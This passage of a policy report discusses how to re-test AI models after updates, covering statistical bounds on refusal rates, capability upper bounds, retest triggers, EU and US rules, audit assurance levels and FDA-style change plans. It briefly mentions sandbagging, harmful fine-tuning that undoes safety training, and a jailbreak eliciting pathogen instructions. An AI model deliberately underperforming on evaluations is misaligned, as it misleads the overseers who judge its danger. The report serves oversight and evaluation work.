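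A non-inferiority test checks only for changes for the worse. A customer may also care if a medical assistant starts to refuse more harmless questions. The evaluator needs about 840 prompts per version to show that a 98% rate has moved by less than two points in either direction.

Sometimes the old test found no failures at all. If a new version also produces none in *n* independent trials, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

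1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n*. For 300 trials it is about 1%. The limit applies only to inputs like those in the trials. Three hundred single questions in English don't limit the failure rate in Zulu, in a conversation with 50 turns, or when an attacker has optimised the prompt. For a failure that would be catastrophic even once in a million uses, a limit of 1% offers almost no reassurance.

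### Capability results as upper bounds

An evaluator can sometimes rely on an old capability result without showing that the two versions are equivalent, because they need only an upper bound. If a model without safeguards could not perform a dangerous task, adding a filter shouldn't enable it to. As long as the weights stay the same,

ability with safeguards ≤ ability without safeguards,

and if the right-hand side was below a danger threshold, the provider can change its filters without a new capability test.

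*Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to versions without safety guardrails as necessary for establishing upper bounds on capability. SecureBio asks developers for snapshots without safety filters or safety training. A snapshot without safety training has different weights from the released model, so using it as an upper bound for that model assumes that the safety training added no relevant skill. This is plausible if the training only taught the model to refuse, but less so if the developer trained refusals and new technical skills together.

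For some dangerous capabilities, Anthropic has reported the highest score over several checkpoints. This score can also serve as an upper bound if the released checkpoint was among them. The highest score tends to come from a lucky run and so exaggerates ability, which is the safer error when assessing a danger.

Either kind of bound can fail while the weights stay the same:

- **Too few attempts.** If a model succeeds in none of ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% with 95% confidence.
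- **Too little computation.** AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt in its network simulations. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, and the institute expected a larger budget to help further.
- **An obstacle unrelated to the skill.** The first Mythos Preview checkpoint did not complete Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that come before the equipment, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack the equipment itself.
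- **Deliberate underperformance.** Researchers call this sandbagging. Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, quotes METR's warning that its preliminary evaluation of o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

AISI also runs a set of shorter hacking tasks, on which it limits models to 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold so that it can compare them over time. AISI says these limits understate what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the token limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. A customer who raised the token limit would have got a different result from the same weights. Scores from the limited test are useful for measuring progress, but an evaluator shouldn't treat them as upper bounds on what a model can do.

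After further training, an earlier upper bound no longer applies, because the new checkpoint was not tested. For example, an evaluator who treated the first Mythos Preview result on Cooling Tower as an upper bound would have been wrong about the next checkpoint of the same model. AISI concludes that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new model release.

A developer can leave a safety buffer between the measured ability and the danger threshold, but that buffer shrinks as models improve. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, leading models would reach a threshold set at four times their current task length in about nine months. The estimate describes successive leading models, so it doesn't predict how extra training will change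 a particular model. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of that trend, which suggests that a developer should test again before the calculated date.

### Three triggers for a new test

Abraham and Bucknall argue that rules often depend on terms such as "material change" without specifying how much a system's behaviour has to change. They propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
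|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score changes by more than a fixed amount, refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts change significantly, or a dangerous capability appears for the first time | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts differ from stored ones by more than a calibrated amount, or the model follows required output formats less or more reliably | Update the documentation |
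| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, filters, document retrieval, routing, tools, computation per answer or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because the provider knows when it edits a prompt and needs no statistics to detect the change. It also covers the changes that rules about model weights miss. But a large service may set it off several times a day, and disclosing a change doesn't show whether it mattered.

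The capability trigger has the opposite weakness, because a change in a benchmark score can't be detected until somebody runs the benchmark. Something else has to prompt the first measurement. A sensible combination would run a short test after every component change, such as a few hundred prompts for the behaviour most likely to change. A full evaluation would follow only if the short test could not rule out a change larger than the margin.

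Any numerical thresholds are only illustrative, because Abraham and Bucknall do not specify which behaviours matter or how much they may change. They also expect providers to optimise for whatever prompts the rules name, leaving the model's behaviour stable on those prompts but drifting on others. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

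Many terms of service could prevent outsiders from running such tests, so Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by auditors, academics and others working in the public interest. To qualify, a tester might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period.

### What laws and standards require

Under the main laws and codes, a changed model may need new documentation or a new assessment. These laws and codes have much weaker requirements for showing that the model in use is the one that was assessed.

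The EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" of an AI system as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, needs a new assessment after such a change, though these duties do not apply yet. A prompt edit could qualify if it had either effect, so the definition covers more than changes to a model's weights.

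General-purpose models come under separate rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses enough computation, with an indicative threshold of one third of the amount used to train the original. Abraham and Bucknall object that this mainly covers fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the surrounding system. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that the threshold can also miss harmful fine-tuning, since training on ten harmful examples took negligible computation and undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training.

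Developers of general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary code of practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep their model documentation up to date, including any material changes, for at least ten years after release. The code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires developers to update their risk report when they have reason to believe that their case for accepting the risks no longer holds.

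The documentation form in the *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* comes closest to requiring proof of a model's identity. Developers are expected to provide evidence of the model's authenticity "where available", such as a hash for files they distribute or a web address for a hosted service. A hash identifies the files, but a web address only identifies where requests are sent, and the provider can change which model answers them. The public may not see the completed form, because the code obliges those who receive the form's contents to protect confidential information.

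Regulators may be able to check whether a deployed model is the one that was tested. The Future of Life Institute welcomed rules under which the Commission, when evaluating a model, could obtain the same access to it as the provider's employees. Commission staff could then compare the hash of the file in use with the hash from the earlier test, if anyone had recorded one.

**United States.** California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must also explain in a published framework how they decide that a modification is substantial, so each company sets its own threshold. The law does not require a hash or an attestation that links the report to the model customers use. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended in 2026 and takes effect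 on 1 January 2027, now closely follows California's approach.

AEF-1, the voluntary standard for outside evaluations, covers the conditions of a single assessment. NPR describes it as a list of questions about those conditions and about conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, applies it by testing snapshots as close as possible to the planned deployment, including in their tools and safeguards, and by disclosing the configuration it used for each evaluation. A later evaluator needs this record to make any comparison, but the record can't show what the developer released afterwards.

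*Frontier AI Auditing*, from the research institute AVERI, goes furthest. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Link between the audited and deployed systems | Estimated cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | The auditor mostly accepts the company's statements | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | The auditor compares statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
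| 3, high | Automated monitoring looks for changes, and certificates lose force after a material one | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the upper levels depend on heavy investment that may not happen. At level 2, the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so checking that signatures match would catch an unannounced update but might miss a careful substitution. Only level 3 is described as having certificates that weaken automatically after a change. The description doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as "material", so an auditor would still need thresholds like those Abraham and Bucknall propose.

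### Safety fixes that cannot wait

The strongest practical objection to re-testing is that it can delay repairs. If a provider discovers that a new jailbreak gets its model to explain how to make a pathogen, it should block the jailbreak the same day. A rule that required a complete evaluation before any change would leave the public exposed for weeks, and might discourage companies from fixing minor faults.

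The provider can sometimes avoid the delay by going back to a version that an evaluator has already tested. If it restores the whole configuration and can prove this with hashes or an attestation, the earlier results apply again without a new test. OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o in about a day, though outsiders could not confirm that everything was back as before. A provider that wants this option has to keep the tested configuration, including the prompts and filters, ready to run.

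When the provider needs something new, it can agree on the rules beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, with three parts:

1. A description of the changes that the manufacturer expects to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results each change has to achieve.
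3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

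A plan for a chatbot's filter might allow the provider to add new attacks to the filter's training data at any time. Before each release, the provider would run 606 harmful prompts to rule out a two-point fall in refusals, a set of harmless requests to check that the filter doesn't block too many, and the new attack. A service can answer that many short prompts in well under an hour. If the update passed, the provider could release it at once and log the results. In an emergency, the provider could release the update first and finish the tests within a fixed period. Until the tests were finished, nobody should cite the old refusal rate as current.

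A retesting plan should compare every update with the version the evaluator originally tested. If each update only has to be almost as good as the one before, small losses can accumulate. Five updates that each lower the refusal rate by 1.5 points would all be within a two-point margin of the previous version, but together they would lower the rate from 98% to 90.5%.

The approach suits medical devices better than general-purpose models. A program that looks for tumours in scans has one main task, and its manufacturer can list most of the ways an update might harm patients. A chatbot has many uses, and further training can affect behaviour that nobody thought to include in the protocol. Agreeing in advance is therefore most convincing for changes to filters, prompts and serving software, where a tester can predict which results might change. A plan that covered further training would need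 tests almost as broad as a full evaluation.
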